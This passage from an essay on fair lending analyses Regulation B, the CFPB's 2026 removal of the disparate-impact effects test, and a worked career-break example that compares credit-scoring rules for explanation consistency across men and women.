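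These rules concern whether the reasons given to each person are accurate. They do not require the reasons given to two people to match, and a lender can satisfy them with reasons that would have been different if it had retrained its model.

They also do little for applicants who got a loan. The CFPB treats a refusal to offer the requested terms as adverse action, which requires a notice, unless the applicant accepts a counteroffer. A woman who asks for a 5 per cent rate and accepts 7 per cent is not owed a notice under this rule. Regime B consists largely of people who would never see their reasons, so only the lender or a regulator can check how the lender reached those decisions.

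### The change to Regulation B in 2026

Until July 2026, Regulation B also recognised disparate impact, which it called the "effects test". Under this test, a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed one group could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less unequal means. The CFPB removed the test in a rule published in April. Section 1002.6(a) now states that the effects test does not apply (CFPB, *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*). The Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* gives 21 July 2026 as the effective date of the amended commentary.

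The CFPB reasoned that the Act, unlike the laws on employment and housing, contains no language about the effects of a lender's actions. Opponents cited congressional reports from the 1970s that endorsed an effects test, and argued that the test matters especially for AI models, where intent is hard to prove. The CFPB replied that neutral policies remain unlawful if they are proxies or pretexts for discrimination, and that disparate-impact liability might discourage lenders from using AI to expand access to credit.

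The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development corporations challenged the change in federal court on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this was the second such suit. Disparate impact also still applies under other laws. The Supreme Court recognised it under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, which matters for mortgages, and some states recognise it too.

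How an auditor makes the pairs now determines which legal question the audit addresses. An exact flip tests whether the model responds to the protected attribute itself, which is close to the question of disparate treatment. Pairs matched without using postcode can reveal a postcode penalty, but under the CFPB's reading that penalty violates the Act only if the lender intended it as a proxy.

### When one standard misjudges people

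The main moral objection to explanation consistency is that the same fact can mean different things for different people. A short run of unbroken employment, for example, may mean that someone has trouble keeping a job, or that they recently returned from looking after a child.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for loans, and the lender approves people whose expected repayment rate is at least 85 per cent. Applicants who have worked for at least five years without a break repay 95 per cent of the time, men and women alike. The other 300 men and 500 women have worked for less than five years without a break. Of these, 75 per cent of the men and 90 per cent of the women would repay. The women's rate is higher because more of them had taken a career break to care for someone.

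A group-blind lender that sees only the length of the run finds that 84.4 per cent of people with short runs would repay, which is below its threshold, so it refuses them all. Its reasoning is consistent, but it turns away 500 women whose repayment rate as a group meets the threshold. A lender with separate rules for men and women would approve these women.

A third possibility is to record why the run is short. Suppose 400 of the 500 women and 60 of the 300 men had taken a caring break, and 95 per cent of them would repay, compared with 70 per cent of the others with short runs. The lender can then approve everyone who had a long run or a caring break, using one rule for both sexes.

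| Rule | Men approved | Women approved | Approved but default | Refused but would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule, length of run only | 700 | 500 | 60 | 675 |
| Separate rules by sex | 700 | 1,000 | 110 | 225 |
| One rule, with the reason for the break | 760 | 900 | 83 | 238 |

Separate rules make far fewer mistakes than the first rule, 335 against 735, so demanding equal weights can make a model both less accurate and harder on women. But separate rules are unfair to the 60 men who took caring breaks. These men repay as reliably as anyone, yet the lender refuses them because other men with short runs do not repay reliably. This is the strongest moral case for consistency. The third rule treats these men correctly and makes slightly fewer mistakes overall than separate rules, 321.

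When better information is unavailable, the dispute is partly about what counts as the lender's standard. A lender with separate rules for men and women could say that it has one standard, an expected repayment rate of 85 per cent, and that it uses sex only as evidence about repayment. Explanation consistency is judged by the weights on individual features, and by those weights this lender clearly has two standards. Popoola and Sheppard take for granted that the weights are the right place to look.

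They also have trouble classifying length of employment. They list it among the features that typically reflect creditworthiness, but say that in the German data it carries a signal about gender from a segregated labour market. They did not match on it in those data.

### Whether a lender may justify unequal weights

A defender of the criterion can accept the career-break example and treat consistency as a presumption. A lender that wants different weights would have to say so openly, show that the feature predicts repayment differently in the two groups, and explain why it cannot collect the missing fact. A high score would then be a reason to ask the lender for an explanation, but would not prove that it had done wrong. American law takes a similar approach to age, allowing a statistically sound scoring system to use it as long as the system does not count an elderly applicant's age against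 them.

Regulation B bars sex and race as variables in a scoring system even when they would improve its predictions, so a good justification for using them is not enough. Separate rules for career breaks could also violate a provision in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) that forbids using assumptions or aggregate statistics about how likely any category of people is to have or raise children. The 2026 rule did not change that provision, but under it for-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for special credit programmes aimed at people who would otherwise not get credit.

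Even the rule that records caring breaks has some legal risk. Regulation B limits what a lender may ask, so the question about the break would need careful wording. The lender has a good defence if it adds the feature because it improves predictions, but if the aim is to approve more women, an opponent could call the feature a proxy intended to advantage them, which the new commentary also forbids.

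In a similar conflict, the Mortgage Bankers Association sued in September 2026 to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule. It argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law bars (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

Training a model for consistent explanations raises the same question. The CEC method uses sex or race to find partners and set baselines during training, even if the finished model takes neither as an input. Grabowicz and colleagues also use the protected attribute in training, to remove its influence without making the model rely on proxies instead. The commentary bars protected characteristics as variables in a scoring system, but it does not say whether a lender may use them to set the weights of a model that does not take them as inputs. One reason the CFPB gave for dropping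 the effects test was a concern that lenders were considering protected characteristics when developing their policies. Measuring consistency is probably safer than training for it, because Regulation B lets lenders collect some otherwise forbidden information to test their own compliance. But when lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they may estimate applicants' race or sex from other data for such tests, it declined.
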